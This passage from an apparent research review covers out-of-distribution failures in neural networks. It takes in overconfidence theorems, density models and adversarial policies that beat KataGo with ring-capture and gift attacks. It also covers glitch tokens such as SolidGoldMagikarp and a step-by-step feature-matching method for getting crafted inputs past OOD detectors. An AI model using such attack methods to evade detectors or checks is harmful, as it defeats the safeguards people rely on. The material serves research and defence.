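Some classifiers, such as radial basis function (RBF) networks, are not confident far from their training data. For an input x, an RBF network computes each class score as a weighted sum of terms exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²), one for each training input x_l. Each term is 1 at x_l and shrinks with distance. Far from all the training inputs, every term is close to zero, so the scores are nearly equal and softmax gives each of the K classes a probability of about 1/K.

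Hein and colleagues calculated how far away is far enough. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training input. For each pair of classes, add up the absolute differences between their bump weights, and let A be the largest such total. Every class probability is within ε of 1/K if

r² ≥ (1/γ) · ln(A / ln(1 + Kε)).

With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 10, all ten probabilities lie between 0.09 and 0.11 for any input at least 2.2 away from the training data.

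This guarantee relies on distance between raw pixels, which is a poor measure of how unfamiliar an image is. A new photograph differs from every training photograph in thousands of pixel values. A plain grey picture is close to the average of all photographs, so it is typically closer to a given photograph than another photograph is. Bumps narrow enough to make the network unsure about grey pictures could therefore make it unsure about new photographs too. Hein and colleagues described finding a class of neural networks with a similar guarantee as a very important open problem.

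### Scaling noise in practice

The theorem doesn't give the size of the factor, so Hein and colleagues measured it. They trained a LeNet on MNIST and ResNets on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They multiplied images of uniform random noise by increasing factors until the network's confidence reached 99.9%, and took the median factor over 10,000 trials.

Most of the scaled images contain pixel values above the permitted maximum, so they are not real images. The researchers therefore also clipped them, lowering each excessive value to the maximum, and counted how many still got more than 95% confidence.

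| Training data | Median factor for 99.9% confidence | Share above 95% confidence after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

The last column doesn't follow from the theorem, because the proof only covers points on the ray and clipping moves an image off it. At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the values in uniform noise to the maximum, so the picture is mostly white with scattered darker or coloured specks. It looks rather like the nearly blank fooling images that Kumano and colleagues found, although it was made without searching over individual pixels.

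ACET, a training method from the same paper, lowers networks' confidence on noise but did not remove the effect. It raised the median factor from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and to about 3 × 10^15 on MNIST, but left it at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

### Bounded images and unbounded records

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded. If a picture's brightest pixel is at half the maximum, the picture's brightness can at most double without clipping. In the example above, doubling raises the confidence only from 0.40 to 0.46. The theorem alone therefore doesn't explain fooling images, whose pixel values are within the allowed range.

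A better explanation combines linearity with the large number of pixels. Consider a linear classifier with two classes and 3,072 inputs, each running from −0.5 (black) to 0.5 (white). Each input has a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 in the difference between the two class scores. In random static the contributions mostly cancel, so the difference is typically around 0.16 and the confidence is 54%. If someone instead sets every input to whichever end of its range favours one class, the image still looks like static to a person, but the difference is 3,072 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 15.4 and the confidence is above 99.9999%.

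This calculation is a rough guide, because a deep network is linear only within each region. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research that attributes large regions of high confidence to the same combination of local linearity and many dimensions. This combination explains why searching works so much better than drawing images at random.

Other kinds of data have no such limits. In hospital records, a single measurement might be far outside its training range while everything else looks normal. Ulmer and Cinà (2020) proved a version of the theorem for this case in *Know Your Limits*. Confidence tends to 1 as one feature grows, provided that in the last region every weight is nonzero and no two classes give the growing feature the same weight.

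They also studied methods that combine several networks, or several random variants of one network, and treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. As the feature grows, all the uncertainty scores they analysed settle at fixed values, so a measurement a thousand times too large may look no more suspicious than one a hundred times too large. These values can still be high if the networks settle on different classes.

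*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) attributes the problem mainly to training, which normally keeps a single best estimate of the weights and ignores how uncertain that estimate is. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns a network with fixed weights. When the weights are uncertain, scaling up the input increases both the leading class's margin over the others and the uncertainty about that margin. Averaging over many plausible sets of weights can therefore keep confidence below 1.

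### Transformers and normalisation

The proof doesn't apply to transformers because they don't divide the input space into finitely many linear regions. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and many transformers use GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their results extend to GELU.

Transformers also use Layer Norm, which subtracts the mean from a layer's values and then divides by their standard deviation. Doubling all the values beforehand barely changes the output, so Layer Norm can stop a large input from producing large scores.

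*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that if a fully connected network of infinite width contains at least one Layer Norm and is trained to convergence, its expected output stays within a fixed bound for every input. Without Layer Norm, some training sets make the output grow without limit. The guarantee depends on the training process as well as the architecture, since the paper also shows that some weights fit the training data as well as possible but produce unbounded outputs despite a Layer Norm. In tests on small networks fitted to simple curves, the output of the network without Layer Norm continued in a straight line beyond the data, while the outputs of those with it soon levelled off.

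A final Layer Norm just before the output layer bounds a transformer's output, whatever the input. Internal Layer Norms don't guarantee this because residual connections can carry a large input past them, as Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) point out in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*. The final Layer Norm produces a vector of d numbers with length at most about √d, before the layer applies its learned scale and shift. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026), the vectors from a small vision transformer with d = 128 had an average length of 12.67, compared with √128 ≈ 11.3, and this average varied by only about 1% between training runs.

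A final Layer Norm bounds the size of a transformer's final vector, so making an image brighter can't drive the confidence all the way to 1. But the bound offers little protection against fooling images. With 1,000 classes, a logit lead of 15 over every other class already gives a confidence of 0.9997. The bound also has to allow high confidence on photographs, since it applies to their final vectors too, and a pattern of dots that produces the same final vector as a photograph of a dog gets the same confidence. ViT-B/16 has a final Layer Norm, and SPOOF still fooled it for nearly every class.

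Bounded outputs aren't necessarily accurate either. Naim and colleagues trained transformers to infer a polynomial from a few of its values, and outside the training range the predictions flattened out at fixed limits. A model trained without the final normalisation had unbounded predictions, but its error still grew sharply. Neither these experiments nor those of Ziomek and colleagues measured a classifier's confidence, so they show how normalisation limits outputs but not how often transformers are overconfident.

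### Why most foreign inputs look less extreme

Collected OOD images, by contrast, often make a network less confident. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023), predictions usually became less confident as the inputs differed more from the training data. The experiments used eight data sets and included convolutional networks for images and a transformer for text. Kang and colleagues measured the difference by training a simple classifier to tell each test set apart from the training data.

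As the test sets became easier to tell apart, predictions moved towards the best answer a network could give without seeing the input. For a classifier, that answer is each class's share of the training data, which is 10% in CIFAR-10.

The formula Vx + a helps reconcile this with the theorem. Scaling an input up makes Vx dominate. Kang and colleagues found that foreign inputs of ordinary size tend to let the constant offsets dominate instead. These inputs fit poorly with the few directions that the later layers amplify, so the signal shrinks as it passes through the network. The offsets on their own produce roughly the cautious answer.

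Adversarial examples are one exception to this tendency. When Kang and colleagues altered MNIST digits to cause errors, the signal became stronger and the predictions moved further from the cautious answer. The same happened when they added speckled noise to faces shown to a network that estimates age. The network predicted higher ages, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

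A network's confidence can also fall only slightly on unfamiliar images. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues had an average confidence of 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test images and 0.800 on SVHN's house numbers, where an even split across the ten classes would give 0.1. Even when average confidence falls, a search can still find unfamiliar images that get almost complete confidence, which is all the existence premise requires.

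### Dividing up a mostly empty space

Nguyen and colleagues' hypothesis applies to discriminative models, whether or not they use ReLUs. These models learn p(y|x), the probability of each label y given an input x, and so divide every possible input among their classes. A CIFAR-10 classifier trains on 50,000 images but divides up all 256^3072 possible images, a number with 7,399 digits.

A network divides the whole input space among its classes, so even a foreign image gets a label. This doesn't fully explain the high confidence, because an RBF classifier also divides up the whole space, yet its confidence falls to chance far from the training data. For confidence to be high, one class's score must stay well above the others deep inside its region. In ReLU networks, linearity causes this.

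We also can't tell from the explanation how much of the empty space gets high confidence. Hein and colleagues tested networks on images of smoothed noise, without searching for ones that would get high confidence. Their ordinary MNIST network averaged 0.463 confidence on these images, while their CIFAR-10 network averaged 0.825. The proportion of noise that fools a network evidently varies widely with the network and its training data.

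### Would a model of the inputs help?

A generative model that learns the joint distribution of inputs and labels also provides p(x), the density of the input. Nguyen and colleagues conjectured that such models would be harder to fool, because a system could discount a confident label when p(x) was low. They could not test this on ImageNet because generative models of the time did not scale to such large images.

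Four years later, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested whether density could identify out-of-distribution images in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). Their main model, Glow, transforms an image through reversible steps, so the image's density can be computed exactly. They reported densities in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density.

Glow trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.386 bits per value on its training pictures and 3.464 on the CIFAR-10 test pictures, but only 2.389 on the house numbers in SVHN. Fewer bits mean a higher density. Each picture has 3,072 values, so with a difference of 1.075 bits per value between the two test sets, Glow assigned a typical house number a density about 2^3300 times as high as that of a typical CIFAR-10 test picture.

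A model trained on the clothing pictures in FashionMNIST also gave higher densities to MNIST's handwritten digits, averaging 1.833 bits on them and 2.958 on its own test pictures. Two other kinds of generative model also gave higher densities to images from the other dataset, and averaging five Glow models made almost no difference. The effect isn't symmetric, because a model trained on SVHN did not give higher densities to CIFAR-10 images.

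To explain why SVHN's smaller variation around roughly the same mean gives it a higher density, Nalisnick and colleagues approximated the log density near that mean for a restricted version of Glow. SVHN's predicted advantage is the sum, over the three colour channels, of the difference in variance between the data sets multiplied by a weight that can't be negative. CIFAR-10 has the larger variance in every channel, so the formula predicts a higher density for SVHN with almost any model parameters. They checked this by moving the pixel values of both data sets towards mid-grey, which raised the densities of both.

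Single-colour images had the highest density, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model. This is a serious problem for Nguyen and colleagues' conjecture, because SPOOF's fooling images are black except for a few per cent of their pixels. A rule that rejects low-density inputs would probably accept many of these images, though it should still reject static.

Nalisnick and colleagues did not test optimised fooling images or a complete generative classifier, so they did not refute every version of the conjecture. They also note that other scores based on generative models can detect out-of-distribution images. Still, many researchers had expected density itself to work as a safeguard, and Nalisnick and colleagues exposed the fault using an existing set of house-number images, without crafting any inputs.

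## What counts as an unknown vulnerability

The discovery premise is that searching for OOD inputs reveals kinds of failure that nobody had listed. Fooling images were such a discovery in 2014. By 2025, a nearly black picture that a network confidently labelled a starfish was only another example of a known fault. Whether the premise holds therefore depends on what "unknown" means and whose knowledge counts.

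### Unknown to the model or unknown to people

Research on "unknown unknowns" defines them by the model's confidence. In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost call an error a known unknown if the model had low confidence and an unknown unknown if the model was confident. Google's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (2021) uses the same definition.

Confident errors are hard to find by ordinary sampling. Attenberg and colleagues give the example of a company that screens web pages for hate speech to keep its clients' advertisements away from it. Fewer than 0.1% of pages contain hate speech. Suppose the classifier correctly labels 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones. In a random sample of 20,000 pages, about 20 are hateful. The classifier misses one of them and wrongly flags about 1,000 harmless pages. Checking the pages the classifier is least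 confident about finds more errors, but not the confident ones.

Attenberg and colleagues instead paid people on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to submit pages that the classifier would get wrong. The payment rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer, up to 50 cents. In an early version, people mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were the easiest errors to find. The researchers then set a separate task for finding hateful pages that the classifier had not flagged.

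The hate speech classifier got 27% of the submitted pages wrong, compared with 9% of a sample spread evenly over the confidence levels. A second classifier, for adult content, got just over 25% of the submitted pages wrong, compared with 16% of the sample. In a quarter of the errors that people found, the classifier had labeled an objectionable page as acceptable with 100% confidence.

These errors had something in common. Attenberg and colleagues trained a new classifier only on pages the workers had found, and it did fairly well on other pages from the workers. It did poorly on the errors from the ordinary sample, and a classifier trained on that sample did poorly on the workers' pages, so the two methods were evidently finding different kinds of failure.

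Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, automated part of this search. In their main example, a classifier has seen only black dogs and only cats of other colours, so it confidently labels a white dog a cat. Their method looks for such errors in a pool of existing pictures:

1. Collect the pictures that the classifier labels "cat" with a confidence above 0.65.
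2. Group them by visible features and by confidence.
3. Ask a person for the true label of one picture from each group.
4. Keep sampling, favouring groups that have yielded many errors while still trying groups with few samples.

With enough labels for 20% of the pictures, the method concentrated on groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs and searched little among white cats. It found errors more efficiently than random sampling or picking the pictures least like the training data. But Lakkaraju and colleagues had created the fault by leaving these dogs out of the training set. The experiment shows that the method can recover a hidden fault, which is easier than finding one that nobody foresaw.

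A vulnerability is unknown to a group of people at a given time if it is a kind of failure that they have not described and their tests have not revealed. The discovery premise needs a definition like this, based on what people know rather than on the network's confidence. Defining unknown unknowns by confidence would include every successful SPOOF image, even though people have known about such failures for over a decade. It would also exclude a low-confidence error, even if it completely surprised the developers.

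### Instance, kind and cause

An instance is a single input together with the network's wrong response. A kind is a set of instances that fit one description specific enough for a tester to produce more of them. "Black pictures with a few bright pixels can get almost any label" describes a kind. A cause is whatever in the network or its training produces the failures. With a correct account of the cause, a tester can predict which changes to the input or the training will make the failures disappear.

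The number of kinds of vulnerability depends on how broadly they are described. "Networks fail on unfamiliar inputs" covers every failure in this field, so under that description nothing discovered since 2014 is new. However, that description is too broad to help testers decide what to try or developers decide what to fix. It is reasonable to call a vulnerability new if someone working from the existing descriptions would not have thought to check for it.

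### Beating a superhuman Go program

The best-documented discovery outside image classification comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling all its liberties.

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search explores continuations. Programmers measure the amount of search in visits per move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

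Positions that almost never arise when KataGo plays itself are OOD for its network. Every legal position has a correct evaluation, so these positions are valid inputs, unlike static shown to an image classifier.

The adversary started with random parameters and played against a fixed copy of KataGo. It trained only on its own moves, so it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies by running KataGo's network, which required the network's outputs but not its parameters. A random player would have lost every game against the full program, so training began with early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary's win rate rose.

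In the first successful attack, the adversary secured one corner and left stones scattered over the rest of the board. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. Under the computer rules that KataGo uses, KataGo got no points for areas that still contained the adversary's stones. The attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, which is about as strong as a top-100 European player. Training the adversary took only 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move, but KataGo won only 1.2% of the games.

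Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attack lost all 1,600 of its next games. When they repeated the training against the patched program, they got a different attack. The new adversary builds a small group, KataGo surrounds it with a large ring of stones, and the adversary captures the whole ring. In most of these games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before it.

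Training this cyclic attack took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a level well beyond the best human players. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it still won 72% of 50 games. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists positions in which KataGo failed to find the right move even after a billion visits.

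The adversary wins without being good at Go. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice player, convincingly beat the adversary in a game recorded on the website's *Human games* page. The attack is also simple enough for a person to learn. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server without any help from a computer. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

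Two other superhuman programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero with the cyclic attack.

Calling the cyclic weakness "unknown" is too strong, because at least one developer already knew about it. KataGo's creator, David Wu, wrote as lightvector in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go* that tests a couple of years earlier had shown other programs struggling with groups that loop back on themselves. Wang and colleagues write that, as far as they know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before, even though KataGo had been public since 2019. Their adversary showed that a weak player can win reliably by steering almost every game into a position with such a group.

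### Attacks on the defended programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with cyclic groups, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and by May 2023 it had lost all 50 test games against a KataGo version that used only 32 visits. But after further training against the defended networks, the adversary won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, again by capturing cyclic groups.

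In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two defences of their own. One was nine rounds of training, in each of which an adversary looked for an attack and KataGo then learned to withstand it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. The table shows how often newly trained adversaries won.

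| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

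The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing. After nine rounds, KataGo beat every adversary from the earlier rounds but still lost to new ones that took much less computing to train than the defence had.

Nearly all the successful attacks captured a ring, with variations in its size, its position and the shape of the group inside it. People find these differences minor and can defend against all of them in much the same way, but training the networks on some rings failed to protect them against others. The attacks are therefore one kind of failure if grouped by how similar they seem to people, but many if grouped by whether fixing one also fixes the others.

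In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the same experiments, Wu writes that the number of possible cyclic fights is combinatorially large. For example, the ring may have a large eye (an enclosed empty space), a small one or none, and the group inside it may be alive, dead or unsettled. Wu expects any one adversary to settle on one or two weaknesses and miss many others.

The gift attack is a better example of a new kind of vulnerability. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, as if it could capture one back. The superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position, blocks the recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. Unlike the cyclic attack, this one involves no ring, and Tseng and colleagues describe it as qualitatively new. It is also less serious, because more search helps KataGo avoid it. *Adversarial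 policies in Go* notes that the attack requires more precision as KataGo searches more, which makes it hard for people to learn.

### From a winning attack to a cause

A win against KataGo is evidence of a flaw but doesn't identify it. Wang and colleagues confirmed that passing caused the early losses, because the attack never won after they banned passing. But the ban didn't explain why KataGo's network was so sure of winning. They conjecture that the games were too different from the ones it was trained on. The network's design allowed for better predictions, since the adversary's own network accurately predicted the results of the same games.

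Wu proposed a more specific explanation for the cyclic attack in a discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. A convolutional network passes information across the board one neighbour at a time. It could count a group's liberties simply by having each stone add its own to the count it receives and pass on the total. This works for a group that doesn't form a ring, but in a ring the count can keep going round and add the same liberties again. A ring with six liberties would be counted as having twelve after a second lap and eighteen after a third, so a group on the verge of capture can look safe.

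Wu had some good evidence for this account. The misjudgement disappeared when someone edited the position to break the ring, even if the group inside remained surrounded. The same programs could judge other difficult life-and-death positions correctly. Large rings that are in real danger probably occur in fewer than 0.1% of natural games, so training put little pressure on the network to learn a more complicated method. Wu was more than 70% confident that the account was broadly right.

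Wang and colleagues also compared the network's internal values for two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one without. The values were similar up to layer 25 but differed sharply in a few channels of layer 26. Training KataGo on cyclic positions changed those same channels. These results suggest where the misjudgement arises, but they don't establish that the network counts liberties twice.

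Wu attributed the weakness partly to convolutions, and the experiment with the vision transformer tested this. A transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly, so it doesn't need to pass counts from neighbour to neighbour. The one tested still lost 78% of games to a cyclic attack. Convolutions are therefore not necessary for the weakness, although the transformer could have learned a similar faulty count in another way. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. A program that plays only against itself may never encounter positions it doesn't tend to create.

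For the gift attack, Wu found that switching between versions of the superko rule didn't change the network's raw outputs. The same shape often occurs in normal games where the rule makes no difference. Wu's best guess is that the network has overgeneralised from these harmless cases.

Researchers can find a successful input without learning why it works. Another of the team's adversaries, for example, passes on its first few turns before starting to play, and the researchers write in *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, that they aren't sure what this achieves. Having fewer stones on the board may make the position unfamiliar to KataGo, or it may resemble games from early in KataGo's training, when the program sometimes passed at random. The delay might also suit the adversary's style. Changing one of KataGo's default settings defeats this adversary, but the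 researchers expect that training under the other setting would have produced a different adversary.

### Under-trained tokens in language models

Researchers identified the cause more fully in an example from language models. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or other short strings from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually create this vocabulary before training the model, using a program called a tokenizer that gives common strings their own tokens. If a string is common in the text used to build the tokenizer, it gets its own token even if it hardly ever appears in the text used to train the model.

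Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, reported a set of such tokens in GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models. One was "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username. Prompts containing these tokens produced strange replies, including insults. Many also made GPT-3 give different answers to the same prompt at a temperature of 0, where the answer should always be the same. Rumbelow and Watkins called this a previously undocumented failure mode.

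Rumbelow and Watkins found the tokens while working on a method for generating prompts that lead a model to a chosen completion, which included studying how the model's tokens cluster. Each token has its own embedding, which the model's layers take as input. Some peculiar strings kept turning up near the centre of all the embeddings, and when they asked models to repeat these strings, the models often failed.

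The odd behaviour makes sense because training mainly improves a token's input embedding when the token appears in the text. If a token never appears, training doesn't fit its embedding to any use, so the later layers receive numbers unlike those they were trained on. Such a token is OOD in an unusually clear sense, because developers can count how often it occurs in the training text.

Land and Bartolo, in *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), trace the problem to this disconnect between creating the tokenizer and training the model. They note that people had seen such tokens in various models but had no reliable way to identify them. Their method analyses the tokenizer, checks the model's weights for signs that tokens were undertrained, and tests the suspicious tokens with prompts.

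Knowing the cause makes the search much easier. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a developer can check them all without first seeing a strange reply. But Go has about 10^172 possible positions, and an explanation based on rings still leaves an enormous number of rings to test.

Rumbelow and Watkins added an update to their post saying that ChatGPT appeared to have been patched by 14 February 2023. The tokens still produced very strange behaviour in OpenAI's playground, where users could try its models directly, so the fault remained in at least some models. A more general repair would be to build the vocabulary from the model's training text, or to remove tokens that rarely occur in that text.

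This case supports the idea that odd inputs can reveal an unlisted kind of failure that affects more than one model. It is weaker support for deliberately searching for failures, because the discoverers happened to notice something strange in the model's embeddings and then tried it as an input.

### What a search can miss

The main objection to the idea that a search can discover unknown vulnerabilities is that it can only find failures its designer has allowed for. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of attacks on machine learning, argues that modelling attacks relies on known unknowns, while unknown unknowns are unpredictable. The designer has to choose which inputs the program may try (the search space) and how to measure success. The search will miss any failure that is outside that space or that the measure doesn't detect.

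The method of Lakkaraju and colleagues has two limits. It only samples from a pool of pictures, so it can't discover that a classifier mislabels foxes if the pool contains none. It also relies on features that distinguish the failures from other inputs. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that without such features no algorithm could do better than a blind search. Paying people to look for errors widens the search, but only to inputs they can think of and find.

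The choice of measure can matter even when the search space stays the same. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) compares several attacks on a model that continues sequences of moves in a board game. Every attack may choose any legal move. One chooses the move after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. Another chooses the move that causes the largest error in the board position decoded from the model's internal values. A third chooses the move to which the model gives the lowest probability, to lead it into unfamiliar positions. None of these measures would give a position a higher score because the model makes a legal but terrible move there.

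A search can find failures its designer did not expect, even though the objection is right about these limits. Wang and colleagues specified the legal moves and the goal of winning, but not the rings, premature passes or gifts of two stones that their search found. Nguyen and colleagues also found fooling images without setting out to. A designer has to be able to recognise a failure when it happens, which is much easier than describing it in advance.

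A more serious problem is that a search tends to stop once it finds an attack that works. An adversary that wins nearly every game by capturing rings gains nothing by looking for another weakness. One response is to reward variety as well as success, as MAP-Elites does by keeping the best image for each class. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) applies this idea to game-playing programs with MADRID, which looks for varied situations in which a program fails. MADRID doesn't require gradients or training an adversary, and it isn't tied to one type of program. But the designer has to decide which differences count as variety, so the search may miss failures that differ in other ways.

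Starting the search from a different point takes fewer resources and can uncover a new kind of failure, but it doesn't do so reliably. Tseng and colleagues found the gift attack by starting from an early version of the adversary that had not yet learned to capture rings. When they used the same starting point against the version of KataGo that had been through nine rounds of defence, the search produced another adversary that captures rings.

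## Crafted inputs that pass out-of-distribution detectors

The usual remedy for OOD inputs is a detector that rejects them before anyone acts on the classifier's output. Detectors are also a good test of whether crafting inputs can uncover unknown vulnerabilities. Researchers had evaluated detectors on collected images for years, and by 2022 several had near-perfect scores. If a search could still find inputs that defeat these detectors, it would reveal a weakness that the benchmarks had not detected.

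Fooling images can get past detectors that reject low-confidence answers, but other detectors use different scores or change how the classifier is trained. Researchers have attacked these by slightly perturbing out-of-distribution images, copying the classifier's internal features for a normal image, searching an image generator's output, and searching natural variations such as rotation and colour.

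### Small changes to foreign images

Projected gradient descent usually starts from an image that the network classifies correctly. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) started it from handwritten digits, Gaussian noise or photographs of things the network was not trained to classify. They picked a random CIFAR-10 class as the target and took 100 steps inside a perturbation ball around the starting image. The attack raised an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's mean confidence on these inputs from 0.53 to 1.00.

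They tested two detectors, ODIN and a confidence-calibrated classifier. ODIN, from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, uses the classifier's confidence after dividing the class scores by a temperature of 1,000 and changing the input slightly. The confidence-calibrated classifier trains alongside a generator of artificial outliers and learns to spread its probability evenly over the classes for those outliers. Both detectors' thresholds accepted 95% of normal images. ODIN detected more than 78% of the unaltered images in every out-of-distribution dataset, and the calibrated classifier detected 83.5% of those from ImageNet.

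The table gives the share of altered images that each detector missed. The limits of 8 and 16 are on the brightness scale of 0 to 255.

| Starting images | ODIN, limit 8 | ODIN, limit 16 | Calibrated, limit 8 | Calibrated, limit 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8% | 97.4% | 46.4% | 47.5% |
| VOC12 photographs | 74.4% | 97.4% | 47.1% | 47.2% |
| Internet photographs | 81.6% | 98.7% | 42.5% | 45.4% |
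| MNIST digits | 72.6% | 99.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 0% | 4.2% | 20.9% | 21.9% |

ODIN had succeeded on noise, but with a different network behind it, it missed nearly all the altered noise images. The calibrated classifier did better, and its miss rate stayed well below 100% even when the search could change the image without limit. Sehwag and colleagues suspect that the search got little useful information from the classifier's gradients. If so, the search was weak, and a stronger one might get more images past the detector.

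They also attacked a network trained on perturbed CIFAR-10 images to resist adversarial examples. The search made the network assign the target label to 22.9% of normal images and 87.9% of noise images. Training on perturbed normal images evidently does little to protect a network against perturbed out-of-distribution images.

Several later detectors were trained against such perturbations, with good reported results. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) found two faults in the earlier tests. Some had attacked the classifier instead of the detector's score, and some had allowed changes of only one brightness level. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked the detector's score directly with changes of up to eight levels, almost all the earlier methods did worse than random guessing. They also perturbed normal images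 until the detector rejected them.

### Copying a normal image's features

Most detectors don't work on pixels directly. An encoder f, usually the classifier without its last layer, turns the image x into a shorter list of features z = f(x), and the detector computes a score d(z). If a foreign image has exactly the same features as a normal one, it gets the same score, whatever the formula for d. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *An Algorithm for Out-of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder*, search for such matches as follows:

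1. Choose a normal image x_in, such as a photograph of Santa Claus, and a foreign one, such as a chest X-ray.
2. Add a little random noise to the foreign image to get a starting point x_out.
3. Compute the squared distance between the two sets of features, ‖f(x_out) − f(x_in)‖².
4. Change the pixels of x_out in the direction that reduces this distance.
5. If x_out has moved further than a fixed distance from the original foreign image, pull it back to that limit. Repeat from step 3, up to 10,000 times.

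Many images must share the same features because an image encoder has far more possible inputs than outputs. The encoder of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, takes 150,528 pixel values of 8 bits each, so there are 2^1,204,224 possible images. It outputs 512 features of 32 bits each, which allow at most 2^16,384 different combinations. On average, at least 2^1,187,840 images share each combination.

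A single linear layer can compute the same features from different inputs. For example, if a feature is the average brightness, brightening half the pixels by ten levels and darkening the other half by ten leaves it unchanged. A layer that computes K features from M pixels has at least M − K independent directions in which the pixels can change without affecting any feature.

The counting argument doesn't prove that an X-ray can have the same features as a picture of Santa Claus, since the images that share features might all be out-of-distribution. Liang and colleagues argue that out-of-distribution images probably cover nearly the whole feature space, but this assumes that the encoder spreads them uniformly. There is no reason to expect that of a trained encoder, so the claim depends on the experiments.

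In the main experiment, they altered a chest X-ray, a lung scan and an image of random noise to match the features of each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. With ResNet-18, the average difference between the matched features was mostly below 0.1% of the largest feature value. The limit on changes to the X-ray and the scan was about three brightness levels per pixel value if spread evenly, and the limit for the noise was four times as loose. A detector based on confidence had an AUROC of 0.643 on the altered X-rays, 0.633 on the scans and 0.500 on the noise.

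The same method worked on a traffic-sign classifier that was over 99% accurate. Liang and colleagues made 12,630 noise images, one for each sign in the test set, and again most of the feature differences were below 0.1%.

They attacked nine detection methods. Where a detector didn't depend on one list of features, they matched the class scores or the detector's final score. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.500 for ODIN, for Outlier Exposure (which trains on collected outliers) and for an ensemble of six networks. It was also 0.500 for a detector of non-faces that combined Glow's density with a correction for image simplicity. A confidence-calibrated classifier, the kind that had partly resisted the attack by Sehwag and colleagues, scored 0.576.

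When this attack works perfectly, the AUROC is 0.5, because every foreign image gets the score of a normal one. A search that instead made each foreign image look as normal as possible to the detector could push the AUROC towards 0.

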